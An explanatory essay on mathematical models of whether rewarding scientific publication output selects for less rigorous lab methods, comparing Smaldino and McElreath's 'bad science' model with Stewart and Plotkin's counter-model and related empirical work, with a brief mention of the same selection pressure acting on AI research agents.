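# Does rewarding scientific output degrade rigor, or can it favor good science?

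## How models of science under selection work

Universities hire and promote scientists largely on their publications, and the scientists who get the jobs train the next generation. Over the past decade, researchers who study cultural evolution (how habits and beliefs change as people learn them from one another) have built mathematical models of this system. They ask whether research methods must get worse when labs are rewarded for output and other labs copy the successful ones.

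Models disagree on whether rewarding scientific output degrades rigor, meaning how well a lab's methods keep it from reporting false results. The reasons they disagree matter for AI agents as well as universities. Agents can now choose a research question, run the experiments and write the paper, and their operators need a score to decide which agents or results to keep. Both cases involve selection on output, because people copy or continue the labs or agents that publish or score more, whether or not anyone intends this selection.

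### Variation, inheritance and credit

The best-known model comes from Smaldino and McElreath (2016), who argue in *The natural selection of bad science* that science meets Darwin's three conditions for natural selection. First, labs vary in their methods. Second, methods affect a lab's success, because some yield more publications than others and publications lead to jobs. Third, methods spread between labs, because students carry a supervisor's habits into labs of their own and researchers imitate successful people in their field whom they may never have met. This process doesn't require genes, since "evolution" in such models can mean change in beliefs and norms over time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evolutionary Game Theory*, 2002).

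Modelers measure success by credit, which in the simplest case means publications, along with the prestige and funding they bring. This is close to practice. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures showing that junior evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had 12.5 publications on average, while those hired in 2013 had 22.

In the 2016 simulation, a hundred labs test hypotheses in rounds. At the end of each round, one of the older labs closes. A new lab replaces it and copies the methods of a lab with a lot of credit, with occasional small random changes. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, also run simulations, but they use a shortcut as well. They assume a very large population in which every lab works the same way, and calculate whether a single lab that took slightly more or slightly less care would earn more credit than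 the rest. If it would, the population moves in that direction.

This process does not require cheating. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, all the scientists are honest and none changes methods to get ahead. They compare the process to the evolution of the giraffe's neck, which grew because longer-necked animals left more offspring, not because any animal stretched. *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022) distinguishes this kind of selection from a more familiar process, in which scientists see what is rewarded and adjust. An example of the more familiar process is scientists in China responding to cash bonuses for papers. According to Smaldino's *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods*, the average bonus for a first-author paper in *Science* or *Nature* was $43,783 in 2016, and Chinese submissions to *Science* nearly quadrupled between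 2000 and 2009, while bonuses were growing.

Scientists can act strategically while selection is also operating, and deliberately imitating successful labs only speeds selection up. But the models don't require any strategy, so a survey showing that most scientists are honest would not count against them.

### Counting true and false findings

Most of the models rest on a few quantities, and one count is enough to define them. Suppose that labs test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The share of true hypotheses, here 0.1, is the base rate (b). A test of a true hypothesis gives a positive result with a probability of 0.8, which is the power (W). A test of a false hypothesis still gives a positive result with a probability of 0.05, which is the false positive rate (α). Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, worked through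 exactly these numbers:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| False hypotheses | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All hypotheses | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

If labs publish every positive result and nothing else, 45 of the 125 published findings are wrong. The false discovery rate, the share of published findings that are wrong, is therefore 36%. Many people expect 5%, but the 5% applies only to tests of false hypotheses, and false hypotheses outnumber true ones here by nine to one. In general, for a literature of positive findings:

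false discovery rate = (1 − b)α / [bW + (1 − b)α]

The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* repeats the count with a power of 0.3, a common value in neuroscience. Labs then find only 30 of the true hypotheses but still get 45 false positives, so 60% of the positive findings are wrong. If researchers know their subject well enough that 40% of their hypotheses are true, tests with the same power give 120 true positives and 30 false ones, and that share drops to 20%.

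Nobody can measure the base rate directly, so people disagree about it. Smaldino and McElreath think it may reach 0.1 in some fields and is probably much lower in many others. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* disputes this kind of pessimism, arguing that if scientists guess right 55% of the time, the false discovery rate is about 5% and there is little to fix. This disagreement matters less for the question of selection than it might seem. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) reran their model with a base rate of 0.5. Fewer published findings were wrong, but the pattern of results was otherwise much the same.

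In the 2016 model, power reflects everything a lab does between choosing a hypothesis and announcing a result, not just the statistical test. A lab could reach perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but its false positive rate would then be 1. High power is therefore not a sign of rigor, and most modelers treat rigor as a low false positive rate. A lab keeps that rate low through effort (e), the care it puts into each study, for instance by using larger samples and better data. More effort usually slows the lab down.

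### Speed and credit per study

A modeler also has to turn a lab's methods into success. The notation differs from paper to paper, but the core is usually one product:

success = studies per unit of time × expected credit per study

In the simplest case, a positive result earns one publication and a negative result (a test that does not support its hypothesis) earns nothing. The expected credit per study is then the chance of a positive result, bW + (1 − b)α, which is 0.125 for the labs in the table. A less careful lab that tests the same hypotheses with a false positive rate of 0.2 gets 80 true positives and 180 false ones from 1,000 tests, so its expected credit per study is 0.26. If the careful lab finishes ten studies a year and the careless lab twelve, the careful lab publishes 1.25 papers a year, of which 36% are wrong, while the careless lab publishes 3.12, of which 69% are wrong.

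The careless lab has two advantages in this example, and either would be enough to put it ahead. If both labs finished ten studies a year, the careless lab would still lead by 2.6 papers to 1.25. If negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, every study would be worth one unit and the careless lab would lead by twelve to ten, purely because it is faster. Smaldino and McElreath therefore expect their conclusion to hold if there is publication bias, meaning that positive results are easier to publish or earn more credit than negative ones, or if a lab that takes less care produces more.

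Later modelers change the assumptions about speed, credit, or both. Smaldino and colleagues assume that care doesn't slow a lab down and that grant money limits the number of studies instead. They also vary the credit for negative results from none to as much as positive results earn. Stewart and Plotkin still assume that care takes time, but in their model effort raises the base rate, so a careful lab tests true hypotheses more often and gets positive results that way. In models where other labs repeat published studies, a finding can gain or lose credit after publication, so expected credit has to include these later changes.

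The same product appears in the newest model, from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI research and peer review. When authors differ in how much they produce, an author earns n(Bp − c), where n is the number of submissions, p is the chance that each is accepted, B is the value of an acceptance, and c is the cost of producing a submission.

The product describes average success, which doesn't always determine which methods spread. If newcomers copy only the very top labs, a method with mediocre average success can spread because a few labs using it do extremely well.

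### Stable states and basins of attraction

Predicting where a population of labs ends up takes more than knowing which lab earns more today. Modelers also use two concepts, stable states and basins of attraction, which can be illustrated with traffic. Suppose a country has no traffic laws, and drivers gradually adopt whichever habit causes them fewer collisions. If 90% of drivers keep left, anyone who keeps right collides often and soon switches. Everyone keeping left is a stable state, meaning that the population returns to it after a small change. Everyone keeping right is also stable. An even split is an unstable equilibrium, because a few extra drivers on one side lead everyone to that side. Any starting mix with more than half the drivers on the left ends with everyone on the left, and these starting mixes make up the basin of attraction of the keep-left state. Basins can differ in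 size. If most cars had their steering wheels on the left, which makes keeping right a little safer, everyone might end up keeping right even if only 40% of drivers did so at the start.

If we replace the two kinds of driver with careful and careless labs, what a reform can achieve depends on the number of stable states. In the 2016 model with power held fixed, labs end up at minimal effort. Rigor decays, meaning that it falls across the population and stays low, and a temporary campaign for better methods only delays the decline. Stewart and Plotkin find a second stable state, with high effort, under some conditions. A population near that state can self-correct, returning to rigor after a small decline. If the decline is too large, rigor stays low, but a single large enough push could restore it permanently.

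Models can have two stable states for different reasons. Liu and colleagues describe something close to the traffic case, in which authors and reviewers each do best by matching what the other group already does. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, when no lab repeats another's studies, a lab's payoff depends only on its own practice. Under the right conditions, that payoff has two peaks, one at minimal effort and one at high effort, and labs that change their habits in small steps move to the nearer one.

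### A reliable literature and rigorous labs

The reliability of the published literature is easily confused with the rigor of the labs that produce it. As Smaldino and colleagues stress, the false discovery rate is a property of the literature, while the false positive rate is a property of the labs. Either rate can be high while the other is low.

If the labs testing the 1,000 hypotheses had a false positive rate of 0.5, ten times the earlier rate, they would produce 80 true positives and 450 false ones. If peer reviewers caught 90% of the false ones, 45 would remain. The journals would then contain the same 80 true and 45 false findings as in the original count, and readers could not tell from them that the labs' false positive rate had risen. In simulations by Smaldino and colleagues, very good but imperfect peer review similarly lowered the false discovery rate while the labs' own false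 positive rate stayed high.

In the opposite case, the literature is unreliable without any bad practice. Suppose labs keep the same methods, with power at 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, but move to a harder subject where only 10 hypotheses in 1,000 are true. They find 8 of those and report about 50 false positives, so roughly 86% of their positive findings are wrong. A run of failed replications (new tests of published hypotheses) is therefore evidence that the literature is unreliable, but it doesn't by itself show that labs have become less careful.

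Publication bias gives the false impression that certain effects exist, because contrary evidence is never published (ASU News, *How evolution can change science for the better*, 2021). If the labs in the table published all 1,000 results, 45 would be false positives and 20 would be false negatives, so 6.5% of the literature would be wrong instead of 36%, even if no lab changed its methods. Which results are counted also affects comparisons of false discovery rates between papers, because Smaldino and colleagues include false negatives in theirs, whereas most other modelers count only positive findings.

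### The competing positions

Smaldino and McElreath hold that selection on output lowers rigor even when every scientist is honest. Stewart and Plotkin reply that competition to publish can sustain rigor if careful labs can pick out better hypotheses. Smaldino and colleagues find that publishing negative results does little to improve labs' practices unless those results count almost as much as positive ones or funders also favor rigorous labs.

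Smaldino and McElreath concluded that replication slows the decline in rigor but doesn't stop it. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, a later rebuild of their model, could not reproduce the simulation in which effort and the rate of replication evolve together. In a 2019 model that Wu and colleagues review, O'Connor finds that selection can favor risky hypotheses, which are unlikely to be true but valuable if they are, as long as successful labs can repeat their success. Tiokhin and coauthors, whose work the same review covers, would rather have selection act on groups than on individual scientists, so that mentoring and careful reviewing are rewarded. Liu and colleagues argue that authors and reviewers can keep each other in either good or bad habits, and that an institution willing to pay for careful checking can move them from bad habits to good ones.

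## The case that rewarding output degrades rigor

Smaldino and McElreath set out to explain why weak statistical methods persist despite decades of warnings from statisticians. They observe that the widespread misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results more likely, true or false, and that misunderstandings which hurt careers are much less common. If researchers' confusion about statistics, the usual explanation, were the whole cause, some common misunderstandings should make positive results harder to get. Selection would produce the imbalance, because researchers who publish less because of their mistakes have fewer students and imitators.

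The paper treats this evidence, along with a long record of low statistical power, as persuasive but not conclusive. Its model tests whether selection could produce the effect among honest scientists.

### The rules of the 2016 model

Each lab has a power W and an effort e, which runs from 1 to 100. In each time step, a lab starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log10(e)

A lab that puts in the least possible effort therefore starts a study in every step, and a lab that puts in the most starts one in 60% of steps. A tenfold increase in effort reduces the number of studies a lab starts by only 0.2 per step. Smaldino and McElreath report that their results hold for any rule under which more effort means fewer studies.

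The false positive rate depends on both power and effort:

α = W / [1 + (1 − W)e]

If W is 1, α is also 1, no matter how much effort the lab makes. At any lower power, more effort reduces α. All labs start with W = 0.8 and e = 75, which gives α = 0.8/16 = 0.05.

Smaldino and McElreath base the formula on the assumption that researchers tend to reason as if their hypothesis were true and choose methods that would make a true effect easy to see. Those methods also produce false positives, unless the lab does the extra work of collecting better data and checking it.

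Labs can publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and one hypothesis in ten is true (b = 0.1). Without replication, a lab's expected publications per step are therefore

h × [bW + (1 − b)α]

### Letting power or effort evolve

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs for a million steps and averaged the results over 50 runs. One lab is replaced at each step, so a lab lasts about 100 steps and a run covers roughly 10,000 generations. Each trait that is free to evolve has a 1% chance of changing slightly in each new lab.

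In one set of runs, effort stayed at 75 and power could change. Power rose until every test in every lab gave a positive result. The direction of this change doesn't need a simulation to establish. If effort is fixed, so is h, and only the chance of a positive result matters. Its slope with respect to W is

b + (1 − b)(1 + e) / [1 + (1 − W)e]²

which is always above zero. A lab with slightly more power than its rivals therefore always publishes more. Most of the additional papers are wrong. When a lab with e = 75 raises its power from 0.8 to 0.9, it gains 0.01 true positives per study, but its false positive rate goes from 0.05 to about 0.11, which adds 0.05 false positives. At the end point, where every test is positive, 90% of published findings are false.

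Smaldino and McElreath call this case unrealistic because no lab could get away with confirming everything. They think institutions could keep power steady, since parts of it are measurable, but peer reviewers find false positives very hard to spot. They therefore ran the model again with power fixed at 0.8 and let effort change. Effort fell to its minimum, according to *Bad science evolves*, a plain-language account of the model for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. At that minimum (e = 1), the formulas give a false positive rate of 0.67, and 88% of published findings are false.

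Other programmers have reproduced these results. For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, a programmer rebuilt the model from its written description without first seeing the original code, and matched the final values of both sets of runs to within 1%. The rebuild uncovered a coding error, which affects only the simulation in which labs' rate of replication evolves. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) also reproduced the decline before using the model to test random audits.

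### A careful lab and a careless lab

Smaldino and McElreath also compared two fixed types of lab directly, with efforts of 75 and 15. (The 2016 paper misprints these as 0.75 and 0.15, which their 2023 correction puts right.) Half the labs were of each type, and no lab could change. Without replication, the low-effort labs had a clear advantage. The formulas show how large it is, and the last column adds a lab at minimal effort:

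| | Careful lab (e = 75) | Careless lab (e = 15) | Minimal effort (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies per step (h) | 0.625 | 0.765 | 1 |
| False positive rate (α) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Chance that a study is positive | 0.125 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Published findings per step | 0.078 | 0.199 | 0.68 |
| True findings per step | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.08 |
| False findings per step | 0.028 | 0.138 | 0.60 |
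| False discovery rate | 36% | 69% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes about 2.5 times as much as the careful one. It runs only 22% more studies, so speed accounts for little of the difference.

The careless lab also publishes slightly more true findings than the careful lab, because it works faster and both have the same statistical power. This makes selection on output harder to correct, since even an evaluator who could count only true findings would prefer the careless lab. Readers, however, have to pick out the true findings from more than twice as many false ones.

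### The two conditions, and the word "necessarily"

Smaldino and McElreath state that their interpretation is robust if negative results are harder to publish, if lowering effort increases the rate of a lab's output, or both. But they did not run a full sensitivity analysis, which would vary every parameter to see when the result fails.

The formula can be extended to include credit for negative results. Suppose a negative result earns a fraction v of the credit for a positive one, and let p be the chance that a study is positive. A lab then earns h × [p + v(1 − p)] per step. Careless labs have a higher p, which helps them whenever v is below 1, and a higher h, which helps them whatever v is. A reform that removes only one of these advantages leaves the other in place. If a reform removed both, all labs would earn the same, so selection would stop lowering effort, but nothing would raise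 it again.

Elsewhere, the paper makes the stronger claim that, without change, existing incentives will "necessarily" degrade scientific practice. The next paragraph says only that rewarding quantity selects for poor methods "in the absence of countervailing forces". The paper later gives some examples of these forces. Hiring committees may read candidates' work, and careers also depend on the importance of a topic and the respect of peers. The paper acknowledges that such factors may be enough to keep research quality high in some fields.

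The model supports the qualified claim. Its labs succeed through publications alone, so it cannot show how strong a countervailing force would have to be. Selection in the 2016 model is harsh, because new labs copy the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs. Smaldino and colleagues later tried a milder rule, under which any lab could be copied with a probability proportional to its publications, and the decline was only marginally less dramatic.

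### Small studies as a career strategy

*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which nothing evolves. A single scientist divides a fixed total of 2,000 samples between exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and confirmatory studies, which check published ones. The scientist also chooses the sample size of each exploratory study. Higginson and Munafò then calculate which choices are best for the scientist's career.

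The number of exploratory papers is the product of three factors:

number of studies the budget allows × chance that a journal accepts a study of that size × [bW + (1 − b)α]

The last factor, the chance of a positive result, is the same as in the 2016 model. Here α stays at 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the scientist can raise W only by paying for more samples.

Rough arithmetic shows why rewarding output favors small studies. A standard two-sided test needs about six times as many subjects to reach a power of 0.8 as to reach 0.2. If 20% of hypotheses are true, the large study has a 0.20 chance of a positive result and each small study has a 0.08 chance. Six small studies therefore produce 0.48 positive results on average, compared with 0.20 from one large study that uses about as many subjects in total. Half of the positive results from the small studies are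 false, compared with a fifth of those from large studies. Higginson and Munafò also account for the resources needed to set up each study and editors' preference for larger samples, both of which reduce the advantage of small studies. They still find that the best strategy for a researcher's career is to spend most of the budget on exploratory studies with a power of only 10% to 40%, and that about half of the resulting publications are wrong. If false positives did nothing for a career, the best sample size would be four times as large.

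In Higginson and Munafò's model, each additional paper adds less to a career than the one before, and novel findings earn a bonus. The model therefore allows for an objection that the statistician Andrew Gelman raised in a discussion of the 2016 paper on his blog. He argued that researchers pursue impact more than quantity, and that almost anyone would prefer one paper in a top journal to five in lesser ones. When a few novel findings count for a great deal in the model, the scientist does best by putting nearly everything into underpowered exploratory work. Smaldino and McElreath likewise expect that prestigious journals would add selection for surprising results, which are more often false.

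Selection raises power in the 2016 model, but career incentives keep it low in Higginson and Munafò's, because the two models define power differently. Higginson and Munafò mean the power of a statistical test, which takes larger samples to raise. In the 2016 model, power belongs to the whole process of reaching a conclusion, and a lab can raise it without extra effort by accepting weaker evidence. A real lab could have low power in the first sense and high power in the second, by running small studies and analyzing the data flexibly until it finds an effect. Higginson and Munafò leave out flexible analysis, and say their estimate of the errors is probably conservative for that reason.

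They also find that journals could change scientists' best strategy. If editors demanded larger samples, statistical power would rise and the share of correct findings would approach 100%, but scientists would almost stop looking for new effects if the samples had to be very large.

### Racing to publish first

Neither model includes rivals working on the same question. Scientists usually give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, so a lab that takes longer risks losing it to a competitor. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan added this risk in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021). In their simulation, scientists copy the research strategies of successful peers, and the main trait that evolves is sample size. Larger samples give more statistical power but take longer to collect.

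One of the modelers reports in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* that rewarding priority in the model led to smaller samples and lower-quality research, and more so when competition was more intense. "Scoop protection", a policy at eLife and the PLOS journals of accepting papers whose findings another team has already published, helped. So did making every study harder to start, whatever its size, for instance by requiring scientists to register their plan in advance. Such requirements fall most heavily on scientists who run many small studies, so some of the bureaucracy that researchers complain about may protect quality.

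There is good evidence that real scientists respond to races in this way. In a preregistered experiment, *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) found that players gathered less information when they had to compete. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied working scientists through the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The archive suits the question because it scores every structure on how well the model fits the experimental data, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work.

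Hill and Stein used what researchers knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the 90th-percentile structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

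Hill and Stein tested whether the pattern arises because important proteins are harder to work with. Controlling for complexity barely changed the results. A better test used structures from federally funded groups whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. If difficulty explained the pattern, it should be just as strong in these groups, but it was weaker. In a survey experiment covering several fields, researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be very competitive.

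The study supports a premise of the selection models, that care takes time and rewards can lead scientists to take less of it. It is not evidence that careless methods spread from lab to lab, because these scientists were adjusting to a race. The damage in structural biology was mostly temporary, because later teams solved the structures again and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The incentive to race is also smaller than in a winner-take-all contest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the same economists found that teams that lost a race were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations.

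### Is the result built into the assumptions?

A reviewer of the priority model complained that its main results seemed "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". The same complaint applies to the 2016 model. With power fixed, both the number of studies and the chance of a positive result fall as effort rises, so their product must also fall. If only publications matter and labs copy the most productive labs, effort can only go down. The simulation adds the path and speed of the decline, and the speed depends on the assumed mutation rates.

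Smaldino and McElreath reasonably reply that an argument that fails in theory can't be the right explanation of anything, so it's worth checking that it works. Writing the argument down also shows which assumptions produce the result, which people can then test. Before the model existed, it wasn't obvious that either of the two conditions would be enough on its own.

Agreement between the models is weaker support than it looks, because they share assumptions. Gelman disliked dividing hypotheses into true and false and would have preferred effects that vary in size, but he expected modelers who shared his objections to reach similar conclusions. Smaldino and McElreath both replied that they also found the division unsatisfying. Higginson and Munafò and the priority modelers changed a good deal, including what a scientist controls and whether scientists copy each other. But in all three models,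 a publication can benefit a scientist whether or not its finding is true, and care takes time or money. If either assumption is wrong for a field, all three models could be wrong about that field.

In the 2016 model, a lab's output rises almost ninefold as effort falls from 75 to 1, a prediction that can be checked directly. Smaldino and McElreath cited the growing publication lists of newly hired French biologists as a sign of competition for jobs, but noted that wider collaboration explains part of the growth. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, separated growth in output from growth in collaboration, with a main analysis of about 90,000 researchers in five fields of science, engineering and health. Researchers who began publishing in 2011–2014 had their names on 22% to 46% more papers in their first ten years than those who began in 1996–1999, while the number of authors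 per paper grew by 39% to 62%. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the change in output ranged from a 9% fall in the life sciences to an 8% rise in chemistry and materials science, and the rise disappeared under other reasonable analyses.

Longer publication lists are therefore poor evidence that scientists are taking less care. But Leibel's data don't show that care has held steady. A typical paper may now take more work than it used to, so scientists could be publishing the same number of papers while taking less care with each experiment. Effort could also have fallen before 1996. And Smaldino and McElreath had already suggested that contributing a little to many projects may itself be a response to pressure for more papers.

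The most questionable assumption in the 2016 model is that care benefits a lab only by reducing its false positives, which earns no reward. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that effort would normally be expected to raise power too, and that they kept the two separate partly for convenience. The assumption matters little at their base rate. Even if the careful lab in the table had perfect power and kept its false positive rate at 0.05, it would publish only 0.091 findings per step, less than half as many as the careless lab.

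Better hypotheses would help the careful lab much more. If care also improved a lab's choice of what to test, the careful lab would publish as much as the careless one once about 36% of its hypotheses were true, compared with 10% of the careless lab's. But even if all its hypotheses were true, it would publish only 0.5 findings per step, while the lab at minimal effort publishes 0.68.

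## The case that competition to publish can sustain rigor

In the 2016 model, labs choose hypotheses at random, but Stewart and Plotkin point out that real labs can choose selectively. A lab that knows the literature, or builds a mathematical model of the system it studies, can discard ideas that contradict established results or make no logical sense. This takes time, but more of the remaining hypotheses are true, and a true hypothesis can give a positive result without careless work. Competition to publish might therefore reward labs that choose their hypotheses carefully.

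Stewart and Plotkin call this work "theory" and add it to the 2016 model, most of which they keep.

### The revised equations

The base rate is no longer the same for every lab. For a lab with effort e, the probability that a chosen hypothesis is true is

P(T) = [b0 + b1(e − 1)] / e

A lab that makes the minimum effort (e = 1) gets the field's weak hypotheses, which are true with probability b0. As effort grows, this base rate rises toward b1, the highest that the field's theory allows. If b0 is 0.01 and b1 is 0.25, the base rate is 0.13 at e = 2 and about 0.22 at e = 7, so most of the improvement comes from the first few units of effort.

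Stewart and Plotkin also changed the equations for testing. In the 2016 formula, effort becomes useless once power reaches its maximum, which is where selection pushes it. Stewart and Plotkin rename this kind of power "efficacy" (V), to keep it apart from ordinary statistical power, and use these rates:

true positive rate = Ve / [1 + γ(e − 1)]

false positive rate = (V/θ) × [1 + (θ − 1)e] / [1 + (θ − V)(e − 1)]

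At minimum effort (e = 1), the true and false positive rates both equal V, so a lab with V = 1 gets a positive result from every test. As that lab's effort grows, its false positive rate falls toward 1/θ, the lowest rate the field's methods allow, and its true positive rate falls toward 1/γ. If γ is above 1, careful labs are so cautious that they miss some true effects, but if γ is 1, their caution doesn't make them miss any.

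Effort slows a lab down just as it did in 2016. Without replication, a lab's publications per step are

[1 − η log10(e)] × [P(T) × true positive rate + (1 − P(T)) × false positive rate]

where η sets how much time effort takes. Higher efficacy always means more publications, so V evolves to 1.

The new testing equations matter as much as the new choice of hypotheses. When Stewart and Plotkin set θ and γ to 1, which restores the 2016 assumptions, rigor collapsed even though labs could put effort into finding better hypotheses. They consider this a flaw in the older formula, because in any real field a careful lab can avoid some false positives. That is a fair reason to change the formula, but it means that theory sustains rigor only when labs can still test carefully at high efficacy.

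### Why free access to good hypotheses doesn't help

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100 labs in three kinds of field, without replication, and averaged 1,000 runs for each kind. In the simulations, a randomly chosen lab compares itself with another, and the better the other lab has done, the more likely the first is to adopt its methods.

In a field with only weak hypotheses (b0 = b1 = 0.01) or only strong ones (b0 = b1 = 0.25), effort fell to its minimum and labs ended up declaring every hypothesis true. But when labs had to use effort to move from weak hypotheses to strong ones (b0 = 0.01, b1 = 0.25), effort rose and the false positive rate settled near its lower limit.

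This is surprising, because labs with free access to strong hypotheses have a better base rate at every level of effort. Stewart and Plotkin highlight the result in the abstract of the 2021 *Nature Human Behaviour* version. The table shows why it happens. I calculated its numbers, which are not in the paper, by putting V = 1, γ = 1 and θ = 25 into the published equations, with effort slowing research as in the 2016 model (η = 0.2).

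| Effort (e) | Base rate, if it depends on effort | False positive rate | Publications per step, if base rate depends on effort | Publications per step, with free access to strong hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.7 | 0.11 | 0.094 | 0.184 | 0.306 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.060 | 0.199 | 0.267 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.047 | 0.210 | 0.237 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.042 | 0.200 | 0.208 |
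| 100 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.167 | 0.168 |

With free access, the number of publications falls at every step down the column. A lab at any level of effort can publish more by taking slightly less care, because it works faster and gets more false positives without losing its good hypotheses. Free access raises every lab's output, but selection responds only to differences in output between labs.

If the base rate depends on effort, a lab that lowers its effort from e = 7 to e = 6 works 1.6% faster, but its hypotheses are worse, so 1.7% fewer of its studies give a positive result. It therefore publishes slightly less.

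Stewart and Plotkin write that science benefits from theory partly because finding strong hypotheses takes effort. In their equations, the time required still pushes labs toward less effort, as it does in the 2016 model, but rigor survives because labs that skip the work lose the good hypotheses.

Free access also yields more true findings per lab, an advantage that the false positive rate doesn't show. Labs with free access end up at minimum effort, where each publishes 0.25 true findings per step, compared with 0.18 for a lab at e = 7 that has to work for its hypotheses. But three quarters of the findings from the labs with free access are wrong, compared with 14% from the lab at e = 7. Stewart and Plotkin define good science by its low false positive rate, but someone who only wanted as many true findings as possible might prefer the field with free access.

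### A peak, a valley and a cliff

In the fourth column of the table, publications fall from 1.0 at minimum effort to 0.18 near e = 1.7, climb to a second peak of 0.21 near e = 7, and then fall slowly.

A lab at minimum effort (e = 1) publishes a paper from every study, and almost all of those papers are wrong, so reducing false positives sharply reduces its output. Raising effort to 1.01 cuts its publications by about 18%. By e = 1.7, most of the false positives are gone and more care removes few of those that remain, while the lab's hypotheses keep improving. Beyond e = 7, the time lost to extra care outweighs this improvement.

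If labs change their methods only in small steps, there are two stable states. A population that starts above an effort level of e = 1.7 climbs toward e = 7, and one that starts below it slides to e = 1. Stewart and Plotkin report that the rigorous state often has a much larger basin of attraction than the careless one. On their scale for effort, (e − 1)/e, which runs from 0 to 1, the rigorous basin covers 59% of the range in this example. But effort has no natural unit, and a different scale would give a different percentage, so we can't infer from the size of the basin how likely a real field is to be in it.

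The rigorous state is much less stable against large changes. A lab that drops directly from e = 7 to e = 1, and so declares every hypothesis true, publishes nearly five times as much as its rivals, and other labs then copy it. Stewart and Plotkin accept that the careless state always exists, and warn that low-effort publication of "any and all hypotheses" is probably stable in every field. In this example the careless state also rewards labs far more than the rigorous one, so a reform that pushes a whole field up to e = 7 lasts only until a lab drops back to e = 1.

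This limit comes from Stewart and Plotkin's shortcut of testing one slightly different lab against a uniform population, a method from a branch of evolutionary theory called adaptive dynamics. Bovier (2019), in *Stochastic models for adaptive dynamics*, explains that a population counts as stable in this theory if no variant it can reach by a single mutation would grow, so stability depends on how far one mutation can go. Kraut and Bovier (2018), in *From Adaptive Dynamics to Adaptive Walks*, worked out what happens when each type has a fixed level of success, as labs do here without replication. If new types can arise only one step from the current one, the population climbs to the nearest peak and may stay there. If rare variants can arise at any distance from the current type, the population eventually reaches the highest peak, which for these labs is minimum effort.

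The preprint gives the maximum change in effort per mutation as 0.01 in the text, but its description of the main simulations has effort changing by 1. The difference matters near the boundary, because a lab at e = 2 would climb to the rigorous state in small steps, but with steps of a whole unit it could also drop directly to e = 1, where it publishes more than five times as much.

The preprint is also inconsistent about θ. In one set of simulations, rigor survives without replication at 1/θ = 0.04, but Stewart and Plotkin describe it as collapsing at the same value in another set. That description is probably wrong, because the equations have a rigorous state at 0.04 and the pair's mathematical analysis gives a limit of 0.08. Stewart's *Simulation code* (2021) is online for anyone who wants to rerun both sets.

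The possibility of a jump matters less if labs can't get away with it, and Smaldino and McElreath doubted that they could. By the same calculation as before, a lab earns more than it would at e = 7 only if its effort falls below about 1.3, where its false positive rate is above 0.16. Journals that could exclude labs with rates that high would remove the reward for leaving the rigorous state. They wouldn't need to make the much harder distinction between false positive rates of 0.05 and 0.08.

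Such journals would also have an easier job than in the 2016 model, where the careless lab published more true findings than the careful one. In this model, a careful lab (e = 7) publishes about 18 times as many true findings as a lab at minimum effort, so an evaluator who could recognize true findings, even years later, would favor the careful lab.

### What a field needs

Stewart and Plotkin find that two properties of a field decide whether the rigorous state exists without replication. Its methods must allow a low enough false positive rate, and its theory must be good enough to separate strong hypotheses from weak ones. To a point, a field can make up for mediocre theory with better methods, or for mediocre methods with better theory.

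The equations show why the two can substitute for each other. At high effort, with V = 1 and γ = 1, further effort raises the chance of a positive result only if

b1 − b0 > (1 − b0)/θ

The left side is the improvement that theory offers. The right side is close to the lowest possible false positive rate when most weak hypotheses are false. If false hypotheses often give positive results even in careful labs, a lab gains little by choosing true ones, and it still loses many publishable false positives by taking extra care.

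Effort also takes time, so satisfying this condition isn't enough to sustain rigor. With b0 = 0.01 and b1 = 0.25, the inequality alone would allow the lower limit on the false positive rate to be as high as 0.24. When Stewart and Plotkin account for time, they find that the rigorous state disappears once the limit exceeds 0.08. If theory can raise the base rate to 0.5, the rigorous state survives at limits above 0.1.

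These conditions are demanding for some subjects. A lowest possible false-positive rate of 0.08 is only slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and it has to cover every source of false positives, including poor measurements and flexible analysis. In a field where one hypothesis in a hundred is true, theory must raise that share to a quarter.

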